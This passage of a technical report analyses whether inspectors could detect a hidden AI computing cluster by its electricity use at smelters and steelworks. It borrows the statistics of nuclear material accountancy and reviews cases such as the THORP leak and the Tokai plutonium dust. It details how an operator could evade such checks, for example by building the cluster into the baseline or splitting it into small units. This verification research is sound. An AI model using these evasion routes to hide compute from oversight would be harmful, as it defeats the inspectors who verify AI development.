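Even then, he would have to test the equation at the mill before relying on it. Zhuo and colleagues analysed 699 heats from a year's operation at a plant that fed its furnace about 80 per cent direct-reduced iron. When they fitted the same kind of equation to the plant's data, direct-reduced iron raised electricity use by more than twice the standard figure. Heats with more oxygen used more electricity, although the equation predicts less. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the extra oxygen made too much iron oxide, which weakened the foam of slag that normally covers the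 arc and keeps its heat in.

Their fitted equations typically mispredicted a heat's electricity use by 23 to 25 kWh per tonne, and a machine-learning model reduced the error to about 19. These errors are 4 to 6 per cent of the American average electricity use per tonne. Random errors largely cancel over the thousands of heats in a year, but errors from a lasting change in the scrap supply would not, and they could look like a small diversion.

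### Why 100 MW is too much for most arc-furnace mills

The hidden cluster in the running example uses 876 GWh a year, enough to melt about 1.95 million tonnes of steel at 0.45 MWh a tonne. Many mills make less than this. According to Argus Media's *New furnaces to support Italian steel power demand* (2026), Italy had 26 arc furnaces at the end of 2025 with a combined capacity of 23.9 million tonnes, or about 0.92 million each, so the cluster would use about as much electricity as two average furnaces.

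A furnace that makes 1.5 million tonnes a year draws an average of 77 MW, so even shutting it down completely would leave the operator 23 MW short of the 100 MW the cluster needs. If he kept the furnace running and bought the extra power, the combined load would rise to 177 MW. Apparent electricity use would then go from 450 to about 1,030 kWh per tonne, an increase far larger than bad scrap and slow heats could together explain.

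The comparison is less extreme for a whole mill, because the site meter also covers casting, rolling and other equipment. Argus Media puts the Italian steel sector's electricity use in 2025 at 13.8 TWh and its output at 20.7 million tonnes, which gives 0.67 MWh a tonne. At that rate the mill would average about 115 MW, and the cluster would raise the mill's consumption by 87 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent at the example smelter.

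The conclusion holds for a 100 MW cluster, but a mill could hide a smaller one. Electricity use per tonne of Italian steel fell from roughly 800 kWh in 2015 to below 700 kWh in 2021, according to Italian steel association figures reported by Argus Media. If a mill making 1.5 million tonnes a year achieved the same saving and hid it, it could run a 17 MW cluster without using more electricity than before. Six such clusters, linked for training runs, would equal the 100 MW cluster in the example.

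Frequent meter readings would help with these smaller cases. An arc furnace stops drawing power while the crew taps the steel and loads more scrap, but a cluster keeps drawing it. At a mill with one furnace, the inspector could look at the lowest readings during these pauses and ask what was still running. The pauses are harder to see at a mill with several furnaces, because one may start as another stops.

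### Integrated steelworks make their own electricity

Coke ovens, blast furnaces and basic oxygen furnaces give off flammable gases. A steelworks uses some of this gas to heat its own furnaces and sends much of the rest to a power station on or near the site. Worldsteel says these gases typically meet more than 60 per cent of a steel plant's energy needs. Many European steelworks are now self-sufficient in electricity, according to *Carbon cycle*, a glossary from the German research institute Fraunhofer UMSICHT.

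Much of the electricity therefore never passes through a public utility's meter. Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, generates 91 per cent of the electricity its steelworks use. It makes 72 per cent of that from waste heat and furnace gases, and presumably the rest from fuel it buys. It also supplies 37 per cent of what it generates to local communities. The flow through the grid connection depends on how much steel the company makes, but also on how much gas the furnaces produce, how efficiently the power station burns it and how much electricity the company sells.

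The steelworks at Cherepovets in Russia, one of the largest in the world, shows how little an inspector could conclude from electricity purchases alone. It uses 5.9 TWh a year, an average of 674 MW, and generates 78 per cent of this itself, according to the trade site Metal Ukraine. That leaves about 148 MW to buy. Its owner, Severstal, planned to raise the self-generated share to 95 per cent by 2025, mostly by using more of the furnace gases. This would have added about 115 MW of generation and cut purchases to 34 MW.

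If a steelworks carried out that plan and then supplied 100 MW to a hidden cluster, it would buy 134 MW from the grid, still less than before the project began. Its steel output would not change. To a grid operator, the plant would seem to have become more efficient, though slightly less so than its owner had promised. Nothing suggests that Severstal has done this.

A 100 MW cluster would add 15 per cent to the Cherepovets load, slightly more than it adds at the example smelter. It would be large enough to detect if the inspector knew both the plant's actual electricity use and its expected use. Both are harder to establish than at a smelter, because the operator measures most of the generation himself and electricity use per tonne changes when he rolls more steel into thin sheet, sells more as unrolled slabs, or moves oxygen production to an outside supplier.

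Repairs cause larger swings. When the operator shuts a blast furnace for several months to replace its lining, the site loses iron and gas. It may buy slabs to keep the rolling mills running and electricity to replace what the gas generated, so its electricity purchases per tonne of its own steel rise steeply. Satellite measurements of furnace heat could confirm the shutdown but wouldn't show where the extra electricity went.

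### A fuel and gas balance

An inspector at an integrated works could start from the fuel, because the fuel limits how much electricity the site can generate. The calculation has four steps:

1. Weigh the coal and coke that arrive, meter the natural gas and oil, and correct for changes in stocks.
2. Measure the gas that each coke oven and furnace produces, and subtract what the site burns for heat or flares.
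3. Multiply the energy that reaches the power station, including any bought fuel, by the station's efficiency, and compare the result with the electricity it reports.
4. Add purchases, subtract sales, and compare the remainder with what the mills, fans, pumps and other declared equipment should have used.

The third step would reveal a generator whose output the operator left out of the records, and the fourth would reveal electricity that the operator recorded but sent to a hidden cluster. An inspector needs both steps, because even a perfect fuel balance shows only how much electricity the site made.

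The gas is difficult to measure because both its quality and its volume vary. Its energy content depends on which furnace it comes from. In an example from the European Commission, coke-oven gas contains 18 megajoules per cubic metre and blast-furnace gas contains 3.3. The inspector therefore has to sample the gas as well as measure its flow.

The power station's efficiency also has to come from tests at the site. The Commission gives electrical efficiencies from 24 to 41 per cent for existing boilers that burn these gases. A station that generates 525 MW, as Cherepovets does according to Metal Ukraine's figures, would need 1,500 MW of fuel at 35 per cent efficiency. An inspector who knew how much fuel the station burned, but had only the published range of efficiencies, would expect anything from 360 to 615 MW of electricity and so could miss two clusters.

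With measurements from the site, he could do much better. If he knew both the fuel energy and the efficiency to within 3 per cent, and the two errors were independent, his estimate of generation would typically be off by about 4 per cent, or 22 MW. Predicting the works' own consumption to within 5 per cent would leave a further error of about 34 MW, bringing the combined error to about 40 MW. These percentages are assumptions, but they suggest that a good balance could detect a diversion of 100 MW at a very large works, with perhaps half the precision of the check at a smelter. Trusted meters on the generators would remove most of the error in generation, and meters on each large piece of equipment would reduce the error in consumption.

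The operator could also power the cluster by burning more fuel. At 40 per cent efficiency, 100 MW of electricity takes 250 MW of fuel, or about 220 million cubic metres of natural gas a year. That should be easy to find in the supplier's records, but harder to find in the total energy use of the works. The Commission puts a modern integrated works at about 18 gigajoules per tonne of steel. For a works making 5 million tonnes a year, the extra gas would raise this by 9 per cent, to 19.6. An older plant could plausibly use that much, but the increase would look odd next to the same plant's figures from the year before.

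An inspector can use carbon dioxide records as a cross-check where climate rules already require them. Tata Steel's Dutch works makes 7.2 million tonnes of steel a year and emits the equivalent of 13 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. Burning another 220 million cubic metres of gas there would add about 0.44 million tonnes, or 3.4 per cent. SINTEF attributes roughly half of the emissions to power supply, so the power station's emissions would rise by nearly 7 per cent, and the inspector should check those first.

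A more efficient power station is the hardest case for the check, just as better cells are at a smelter. If the owner of the 525 MW station raised its efficiency from 35 to 42 per cent, he would get about 100 MW more from the same gas, with no change in carbon dioxide or steel output. The inspector would have to test the new equipment or put his own meter on it.

### Rolling mills, oxygen plants and hydrogen

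Much of the disagreement between published figures for steel's electricity use comes from what each one includes. According to Cappel, in a paper for the Association for Iron & Steel Technology, arc-furnace mills usually count the furnace, the ladle furnace that adjusts the steel's composition, the casting machine and equipment such as cranes and dust filters. They count rolling separately, and they usually leave out the electricity used to make the oxygen they buy, which is covered only in its price.

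Using the wrong definition of electricity use per tonne can make the check as imprecise as bad scrap does. Argus Media estimates that a new furnace near Padua will use about 500 GWh a year to make 750,000 tonnes, but it applies the figure for the whole Italian sector, 0.67 MWh a tonne, to one furnace. At 0.45 MWh a tonne, the furnace alone would need about 340 GWh. An inspector who made the same substitution would allow the operator an extra 19 MW.

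Rolling mills need separate meters and tonnage figures, because some roll slabs that another plant made. Oxygen plants are a smaller problem. Making a cubic metre of oxygen takes about half a kilowatt-hour, and the Commission's survey found that arc furnaces use 5 to 65 cubic metres per tonne of steel. Even at the highest rate, oxygen adds only about 33 kWh per tonne, or less than 6 MW at the 1.5-million-tonne mill. A mill can also store oxygen and make it when power is cheap, an option that *Provision of Demand-Side Flexibility through the Integration of Power-to-Gas Technologies* (2025) examines. Storage would distort a daily comparison much more than an annual one.

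Hydrogen could change the result for arc-furnace mills. Steelmakers want to use hydrogen instead of coal or natural gas to remove oxygen from ore, and to make the hydrogen by splitting water with electricity. Zhuo and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3.5 MWh per tonne of steel for the whole process, nearly eight times what a scrap-fed furnace needs. A plant making 2 million tonnes a year this way would use 7.0 TWh, the same as the example smelter, so 100 MW would again be an eighth of its load.

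Plants of that size may soon be common in Europe. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, counts eight confirmed projects for direct-reduced iron between 2026 and 2030, with a combined capacity of about 17 million tonnes a year. Those that start on natural gas and move to hydrogen later would have good reason to build a grid connection several times larger than they first need. For some years, an operator could have hundreds of megawatts of spare grid capacity at a working steel plant.

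But the electrolyser that splits the water obeys Faraday's law, just as an aluminium cell does. Making a kilogram of hydrogen takes 26.6 kiloampere-hours, or about 50 kWh at a typical 1.9 volts. An inspector who metered the electrolyser's current and the hydrogen leaving it could check most of the plant's electricity almost as closely as at a smelter. He could check the arc furnace separately, and a missing 100 MW there would be too large to overlook.

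## How does nuclear material accountancy detect missing material?

Nuclear inspectors compare the amount of plutonium or uranium a plant should hold, according to its records, with the amount they measure. If the gap is larger than measurement errors could explain, someone may have taken material for a weapon. Inspectors have used this method for more than fifty years, and a check on a smelter's electricity would use much of it too.

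Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for the inspection agreements. A state that signs one accepts safeguards, meaning IAEA inspections and record checks, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Accountancy is the main safeguard, and seals and cameras support it.

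### Closing a balance

Each plant consists of one or more material balance areas. As the IAEA (2022) explains in its *Safeguards Glossary*, these are areas where the operator can measure every transfer in or out and can also measure the stock inside. The period between two full stocktakings, usually a year, is the material balance period. At the end of it the operator calculates the material unaccounted for (MUF):

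MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

The first three terms give the book inventory, which is the amount that should be in the area. The closing inventory is the amount the operator finds there. For example, a plant might start the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receive 8,000 kg, ship 7,960 kg and end with 190 kg. Its book inventory would be 240 kg, so its MUF would be 50 kg.

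Whether 50 kg is alarming depends on the plant. A reactor keeps its fuel in separate assemblies that inspectors can count and identify, so its MUF should be zero, and any other figure means that there is a mistake or that fuel is missing. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. Its staff calculate the amount of plutonium in a tank from the volume of liquid and the concentration in a sample, and every measurement has some error. The MUF is therefore almost never zero, and if nobody is stealing, it is as likely to be negative (an apparent gain of plutonium) as positive.

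The operator combines the errors in all four terms into a standard deviation for the whole balance, written σMUF. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects σMUF to be about 1 per cent of the plutonium that passes through the plant, a value it set in the 1970s from operating experience. It expects 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 per cent for making plutonium fuel and 25 per cent for stores of waste.

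### How much matters, and how soon

A significant quantity is the IAEA's term for the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, including an allowance for processing losses. The deadline for detecting a loss depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the IAEA's standard deadlines, called timeliness goals. The IAEA may relax them for states where it has found no sign of undeclared material.

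| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

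Inspectors also have to choose how large a MUF should trigger an alarm. A lower threshold raises the detection probability, which is the chance of an alarm when a given amount is missing, but it also raises the false-alarm probability, which is the chance of an alarm when nothing is missing. To improve one without worsening the other, inspectors have to measure more accurately. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability low, at 1 per cent for instance, because inspectors have to investigate every alarm. According to Lyman, the IAEA's advisers in the 1970s settled on a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent and a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent.

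### Why a large plant can hide a bomb's worth

A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with an uncertainty of 1 per cent has a σMUF of 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. The 50 kg in the example above would raise no suspicion, since the plant would often report a MUF of that size even if no material had been diverted.

With a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. If someone then takes 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises from 5 per cent to only about 6 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations. That requires a loss of 3.29 × 80 kg, or 263 kg, enough for about 33 bombs.

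To detect 8 kg with the same confidence, the operator would need to measure about 33 times more accurately, reducing σMUF to 2.4 kg, or 0.03 per cent of the year's throughput.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington campaign group. Lyman reports that Miller calculated 246 kg for Japan's planned plant at Rokkasho, which implies that he assumed a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes. Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own goals at large plutonium plants. He thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by those goals, partly because they also pushed national authorities to guard against theft by insiders.

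The IAEA had already accepted that accountancy alone could not detect 8 kg of missing material at such plants. It used a looser target, the accountancy verification goal, based on what each plant's measurements could detect. The IAEA left this target out of the criteria it issued in 1991. Some people saw the omission as an attempt to tighten standards, but Lyman suspects it also hid an embarrassing weakness.

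Jim Lovett, a former IAEA official, defended the inspectors in "International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective" (American Physical Society, *Physics and Society*, 1990), which covered both the inspection methods of the time and newer ones. He and Miller reached opposite conclusions, but Miller's arithmetic could be right and a plant still be well guarded, if other measures were likely to catch a thief whom the accounts would miss.

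A σMUF of 80 kg means that inspectors could not tell from the balance whether 80 kg was missing, so it is not an estimate of how much is missing. Critics have sometimes drawn too much from the 1 per cent figure. The Wisconsin Project's *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan*, testimony against the agreement, predicted that enough plutonium for hundreds of bombs would go unaccounted for over the life of the deal.

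Lyman also argues that after the attacks of September 2001 the public would tolerate more false alarms in return for better detection. Accepting more false alarms would not help much in detecting the loss of one significant quantity (8 kg) at a plant of this size. If inspectors accepted one false alarm every five years, the chance of an alarm would be about 23 per cent in a year when 8 kg disappeared, compared with 20 per cent in a year when nothing did.

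### More frequent balances

A more promising remedy is to draw up the balance more often. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps a running record of the material in each tank and machine and shares it with the inspectors, who can then draw up a balance every month or week without stopping the plant. Less plutonium passes through the plant in a shorter period, so a 1 per cent error amounts to less plutonium.

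| Balance closed | Plutonium handled | σMUF at 1% | Loss detected with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| Every month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Every week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

On these figures, weekly balances would detect the loss if someone took 8 kg all at once. But the table leaves out errors in measuring the stock, which do not shrink when the period is shorter. Suppose the plant always holds about 200 kg and can measure it to within 2 per cent, or 4 kg. Each balance uses measurements of both the opening and the closing stock, so the weekly σMUF would rise from 1.5 to about 6 kg and the detectable loss from 5 to about 19 kg. Some of the stock is inside running machinery, where the operator can only estimate it.

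A thief could also spread the removal over a year, taking about 150 grams a week. Inspectors would then have to add up the weekly results. This would help with random errors, which partly cancel, but not with systematic errors, which stay the same from one measurement to the next. For example, a flow meter that reads 1 per cent high every week would also overstate the year's total by 1 per cent.

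### Seals, cameras and spot checks

Cameras and seals do not become less effective as a plant gets bigger. If a camera records a container leaving through a door that should be closed, inspectors learn of it even if the uncertainty in the plant's material balance (σMUF) is 80 kg. Seals also save work, because inspectors do not have to remeasure the fuel in a reactor core if it has stayed under seal since their last stocktaking. They must still check that nobody has tampered with the seals and cameras.

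Inspectors also need their own measurements, because the operator supplies the figures in the balance and may have falsified them. The IAEA distinguishes two methods of concealment. In "diversion into MUF", the operator keeps accurate records and hopes that the missing amount will pass as measurement error. In "diversion into D", where D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors', the operator removes material but leaves it in the records. The books then balance even though the containers hold less than recorded, so inspectors can detect the diversion only by measuring the containers themselves.

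They rarely have time to measure them all, so they take a random sample. To have a detection probability of 1 − β, they need to check

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

containers, where N is the number in the store and D is now the number that the thief must have tampered with. For example, a store might hold 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wanted 8 kg could empty four of them, and the inspectors would have to check 438 cans for a 90 per cent chance of finding one. If he took a tenth of the plutonium from each of 40 cans instead, a sample of 56 would probably include one of them. The inspectors would then need instruments accurate enough to notice that a tenth was missing.

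An operator can also adjust the MUF by reporting losses that nobody checks. He might claim that more plutonium than usual went out with the waste, which is hard to disprove because plutonium in waste is difficult to measure.

### The leak at THORP

In 2005, accountants at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in Britain, noticed a large loss of plutonium months late, but still before the safety staff did. A pipe had broken where it joined one of the tanks in which the operator measured incoming material, and dissolved fuel was leaking onto the floor of a heavily shielded room that nobody could enter.

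A camera inspection found the leak on 20 April 2005, according to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005). By then about 83,000 litres had escaped. The liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, according to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, while Lyman gives 19 tonnes and 190 kg. By either estimate, at least 20 significant quantities of plutonium had leaked.

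Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* reports that British safety inspectors thought metal fatigue was the most likely cause of the leak. The tank hung from supports and swayed when its contents were stirred, and neither the designers nor the engineers who changed its operation around 1997 had properly considered how this would affect the pipes. The plant's safety case assumed that staff would find any such leak within a few days, but this one began before August 2004, according to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*. Several safety instruments were faulty, and operators failed to monitor others.

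The first warning came from the shipper/receiver difference, the gap between the amount a sender declares and the amount the recipient measures. The safeguards department noticed an odd figure in March 2005, and staff took another month to establish that there was a leak. The accountants may have been quicker than the eight-month figure suggests, because World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* dates the complete break in the pipe to January 2005, when the leak sped up.

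Even two months would have been too slow, because Euratom, the European inspectorate responsible for the plant, shared the IAEA's goal of detecting the loss of 8 kg within a month. The operator said afterwards that its accounts were meant to give overall balances, not to track material from day to day. Lyman points out that company and Euratom officials had jointly claimed in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational at THORP, a claim he calls a bluff.

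Nobody at THORP was trying to hide the loss, and the plutonium never left the building. A thief could have falsified the measurements or taken much smaller amounts.

### The dust at Tokai

The operator of the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, Japan, knew roughly where the missing plutonium was but could not prove that all of it was there. The plant opened in 1988 to make reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. Workers handled the powder in glove boxes, sealed chambers with gloves built into the walls. Powder stuck to the equipment and collected in cracks and corners, where the operator could not count it in a normal stocktaking. By 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg of plutonium.

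The operator, a government-funded corporation called PNC, had worked with the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States on instruments that could measure the powder from outside the boxes. The instruments had an overall uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or about 10 kg on 69 kg. Even if they had measured the full 69 kg, the IAEA could not have ruled out that enough for a bomb was missing. The IAEA asked PNC to cut the boxes open and measure the powder directly, and PNC resisted.

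The Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public in May 1994. Japanese officials confirmed on 10 May that the plutonium had built up as dust inside 17 glove boxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). PNC then agreed to shut the plant and recover the material. It spent $100 million to remove and clean the old boxes and install new ones. In November 1996, eight years after the plant opened, PNC announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

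An unresolved balance can do political damage even if nobody has stolen anything. In a June 1994 statement that the IAEA (1994) circulated, North Korea, which was itself suspected of diverting plutonium, used the case to accuse the agency of favouring Japan.

The solution at Tokai was to recount the material. Ten years later, Japan was still recounting on a smaller scale. According to CNIC's *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, most of the material unaccounted for (MUF) in the country's 2004 plutonium account was a gain, because new instruments could measure material stuck in glove boxes, which was then added back.

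### What carries over to electricity

An inspector at a smelter could use the same basic procedure. He would draw a boundary around the site, measure what crosses it, subtract the electricity accounted for from the electricity supplied, and compare the difference with its standard deviation. The boundary must include every power line, just as a material balance area must include every pipe and door. He would also have to choose a false-alarm probability and decide in advance how large a diversion he needed to find.

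An inspector checking the smelter's electricity would have a much easier target. At the reprocessing plant, 8 kg is 0.1 per cent of a year's throughput, while 100 MW is 12.5 per cent of the smelter's supply in the running example. The inspector could therefore tolerate far larger errors than the 1 per cent that makes missing plutonium so hard to detect.

Waiting makes a plutonium theft harder to detect but a hidden cluster easier. Someone who has taken enough plutonium for a bomb can stop, and the missing 8 kg is 5 per cent of the throughput in the week he takes it but only 0.1 per cent of the year's. A hidden cluster has to keep drawing power, so 100 MW is an eighth of the smelter's electricity over either a week or a year. The inspector can wait for random variations to average out, although the cluster will be running in the meantime.

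The main disadvantage is that electricity cannot be measured again later. Plutonium stays where someone puts it, apart from a small and predictable loss through radioactive decay, so PNC could open its glove boxes in the 1990s and find powder left there years before. A smelter, however, uses electricity as soon as it arrives. An inspector who suspects in October that the meter was wrong in March can examine only the records from March, such as the potline current, the plant's output and the grid operator's readings.

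No conservation law connects the smelter's total electricity with its metal either, because Faraday's law fixes only the charge. The electricity used per tonne is an operating ratio, which an inspector has to estimate from the plant's past performance. The inspector could confirm how much metal the plant had made by drawing up a true material balance for the aluminium, from the alumina that arrives to the metal that leaves. But the account would still balance if an eighth of the electricity was going to a hidden cluster, because no aluminium would be missing.

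The shipper/receiver difference is a closer parallel to the electricity check than MUF, because it can also depend on a calculated figure. Nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a used fuel assembly, so the reactor's owner estimates it from how the reactor has run. At another plant in Tokai, which reprocessed used fuel, the estimates proved too high. Dawn reported in 2003 that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than expected. The Japanese government denied that anyone had removed plutonium illicitly, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003).

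A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg of the gap to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to scraps of fuel casing, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could have known these amounts so precisely. The original gap was enough plutonium for 25 bombs, yet it was nearly 3 per cent of the expected total, about as much as electricity use per tonne might drift at a smelter that diverts no power. The same percentage at the example smelter would be 24 MW, about a quarter of the diversion.

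Diverting electricity also requires a different deception from stealing plutonium. Someone who steals plutonium has to hide a shortage, and can claim that the material went into waste, substitute dummy items, or borrow plutonium from another plant during inspections. Someone who diverts electricity has to hide a surplus, because the meter shows more electricity than the reported metal can account for. He has to keep some of the supply off the meter, exaggerate what his cells and other equipment use, or invent output. Because a smelter sells its product, any invented tonnes would also need buyers.

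An alarm at a smelter should also be easier to resolve than one at a plutonium plant. PNC needed more than two years and $100 million to account for about 60 kg of plutonium that had settled as dust inside its equipment. An inspector who found 100 MW of unexplained electricity could follow the cables to whatever was using it, if they had the right to enter every building on the site.

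## How large a diversion would one plant's figures reveal?

If an inspector knew to within 2 per cent how much electricity the example smelter needs per tonne, a diversion of 100 MW would almost certainly set off an alarm. If the inspector knew it only to within 5 per cent, the chance of an alarm would be just under half. The inspector would miss a 10 MW cluster in either case. These results assume that the plant reports its output honestly and that the meter can be trusted.

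### The error in the gap

In symbols, unexplained electricity is

U = E − kQ − A

where E is the metered electricity, k is the plant's normal specific electricity consumption, Q is its output and A is the electricity that declared other loads used. For the example smelter, in round figures, E is 7,000 GWh a year, k is 14 MWh a tonne, Q is 437,400 tonnes and A is zero, which gives the familiar gap of 876 GWh.

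Every term has some error. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of U comes from adding their squares:

σ(U)² = σ(E)² + (Q × σ(k))² + (k × σ(Q))² + σ(A)²

The error in k matters most because it applies to every tonne. Suppose the meter and the weighbridge are each accurate to 0.5 per cent and the inspector knows k to 2 per cent:

| Source of error | Assumed size | Effect on U |
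|---|---|---|
| Metered electricity | 0.5% | 35 GWh |
| Output | 0.5% | 31 GWh |
| Normal electricity per tonne | 2% | 122 GWh |
| All three combined | | 131 GWh |

Nearly all of the total error comes from k, so the inspector can usually ignore the other two sources. The total error has a standard deviation of 122 GWh, so the gap of 876 GWh is about seven standard deviations. If the inspector knows k only to 5 per cent, the standard deviation rises to 306 GWh and the same gap is less than three standard deviations.

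Both percentages are assumptions. Two per cent might be reasonable for an inspector who has followed a plant for years, since an established smelter's electricity consumption per tonne probably drifts by about that much. If the inspector has to judge the plant by comparing it with others of similar age and design, five per cent might be more suitable. A single standard for all smelters would be less accurate, because their consumption ranges from about 13 to almost 17 MWh a tonne.

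### From standard deviations to megawatts

Suppose the inspector raises an alarm when U exceeds three standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, an honest plant would set off the alarm about once in 740 tests. In the example, three standard deviations come to 367 GWh a year if the inspector knows k to 2 per cent and 919 GWh if he knows it to 5 per cent. Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, these are 42 MW and 105 MW.

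A diversion exactly as large as the alarm level has only an even chance of discovery, because the error is as likely to hide part of it as to exaggerate it. The chances for other sizes, if the operator takes the power from the potlines, are:

| Power diverted | Chance of an alarm, k known to 2% | Chance of an alarm, k known to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 MW | 1% | 0.3% |
| 25 MW | 8% | 1% |
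| 50 MW | 63% | 5% |
| 100 MW | over 99.9% | 44% |
| 150 MW | over 99.9% | 95% |

A 10 MW cluster uses 88 GWh a year, which is less than one standard deviation in both columns. It could still run roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents of current hardware.

The operator can improve his odds of avoiding detection a little by buying the extra power and leaving the potlines at full load. The error in k then applies to 500,000 tonnes, which raises the alarm levels to 48 MW for a 2 per cent error and 120 MW for a 5 per cent error. Lowering the current and insulating the cells helps him more, because an inspector who assumes 14 MWh a tonne would then detect only 71 MW of the 100 MW diverted. This would still set off the alarm 97 per cent of the time with a 2 per cent error, but only 15 per cent of the time with a 5 per cent error.

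Because the error is a percentage of the plant's load, a larger cluster can go undetected at a larger plant. The steel figures below are rougher than the others. The figure for the arc-furnace mill is based on the assumption that the inspector knows consumption per tonne to within 10 per cent. The figure for the integrated works is based on the error of about 40 MW estimated earlier for a good fuel and gas balance.

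| Plant | Average load | Standard deviation | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small smelter, like Massena | 240 MW | 5 MW | 14 MW |
| Example smelter at full output | 800 MW | 16 MW | 48 MW |
| Very large smelter | 1,260 MW | 25 MW | 76 MW |
| Arc-furnace mill making 1.5 million tonnes | 115 MW | 12 MW | 35 MW |
| Integrated steelworks, like Cherepovets | 674 MW | 40 MW | 120 MW |

At the integrated works, a diversion of 100 MW would exceed the detection threshold only about three times in ten. To detect it more often, an inspector would have to accept more false alarms or install their own meters on the generators.

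### Why waiting does not fix a wrong standard

Some errors cancel over time. At the end of a month, for example, the crew may not yet have siphoned off and weighed all the metal the cells have made. A day's output at the example smelter is about 1,370 tonnes. If that metal is counted in the next month instead, the plant seems to have 26 MW of unexplained load in the first month and 26 MW less load than expected in the second.

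The table assumes an error of 2 per cent in k, which is systematic and so does not average out. It also assumes random errors of 12 MW in a typical month, about what would result from counting half a day's metal in the wrong month.

| Time observed | Random error | Error from k | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 25 MW | 14 MW | 86 MW |
| 1 month | 12 MW | 14 MW | 55 MW |
| 1 year | 3.5 MW | 14 MW | 43 MW |
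| 5 years | 1.5 MW | 14 MW | 42 MW |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few months of data. Four more years would lower the alarm level by about 1 MW, so an inspector who wants to find smaller clusters has to learn more about the plant.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) derive the same kind of limit for AI chips. The amount of hidden work that a trusted power meter cannot rule out grows with the uncertainty in energy per operation. On Nvidia A100s, this amount was as much as 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. It fell to 0.059 times that capacity only under several restrictions, some of which inspectors cannot yet enforce.

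### What a plant's own history can and cannot reveal

The obvious way to learn k is from the plant's past electricity use. Factories already do this to save money. A guide from SEAI, Ireland's energy agency, advises managers to set a baseline for expected consumption and investigate periods when use appears too high. In training material from ADDC, an electricity distributor in Abu Dhabi, the manager picks a period when the process was stable, fits a line relating energy to output, and then adds up the differences between actual and predicted consumption.

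This method detects changes. If the example smelter used 14.0 MWh per tonne for three years and then 16.0, the inspector would see the increase even if he didn't know what other smelters use.

But a cluster that was already running when the records began would become part of the baseline. The inspector would divide 7,000 GWh by 437,400 tonnes, conclude that this plant normally needs 16.0 MWh a tonne, and find no unexplained electricity in any later year. He could still compare the plant with others, but that comparison would have an error of 5 per cent or worse. A state that expected to sign an agreement would therefore have a reason to install its chips before the records began.

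In principle, an inspector could use the fitted line to detect a cluster that was there from the start. Potlines use less electricity when they make less metal, but a cluster draws the same power regardless of the smelter's output. If the inspector extended the line to zero output, the cluster would appear as part of the plant's fixed load.

In practice a smelter's output hardly varies, so the line is hard to extend. If monthly output varies by 2 per cent around its average and the monthly random error is 12 MW, three years of data would give an estimate of the fixed load with a standard deviation of about 100 MW, as large as the diversion itself. If production were cut to 65 per cent of normal for six of the 36 months, the error would fall to about 15 MW. Tiwai Point's cut in 2024 was about that deep. The inspector would still have to exclude the restart months.

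### Testing every month

Monthly tests could find a diversion sooner than a yearly one, but each would have less evidence behind it. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg worked out the mathematics of this trade-off for reprocessing plants in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (1985). They assumed that a thief would spread a fixed loss over the year in whatever way was hardest to detect. Testing the total for the whole year then gives the highest guaranteed chance of detection, and the monthly balances add nothing to it, but the result comes only at the end of the year.

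Engineers and inspectors often compromise with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, test. It keeps a running total of small excesses, so that several slightly suspicious months can together set off an alarm. Each month the inspector divides the unexplained electricity by its standard deviation to get a score, z. He then updates the total:

new total = old total + z − 0.5, or zero if that is negative

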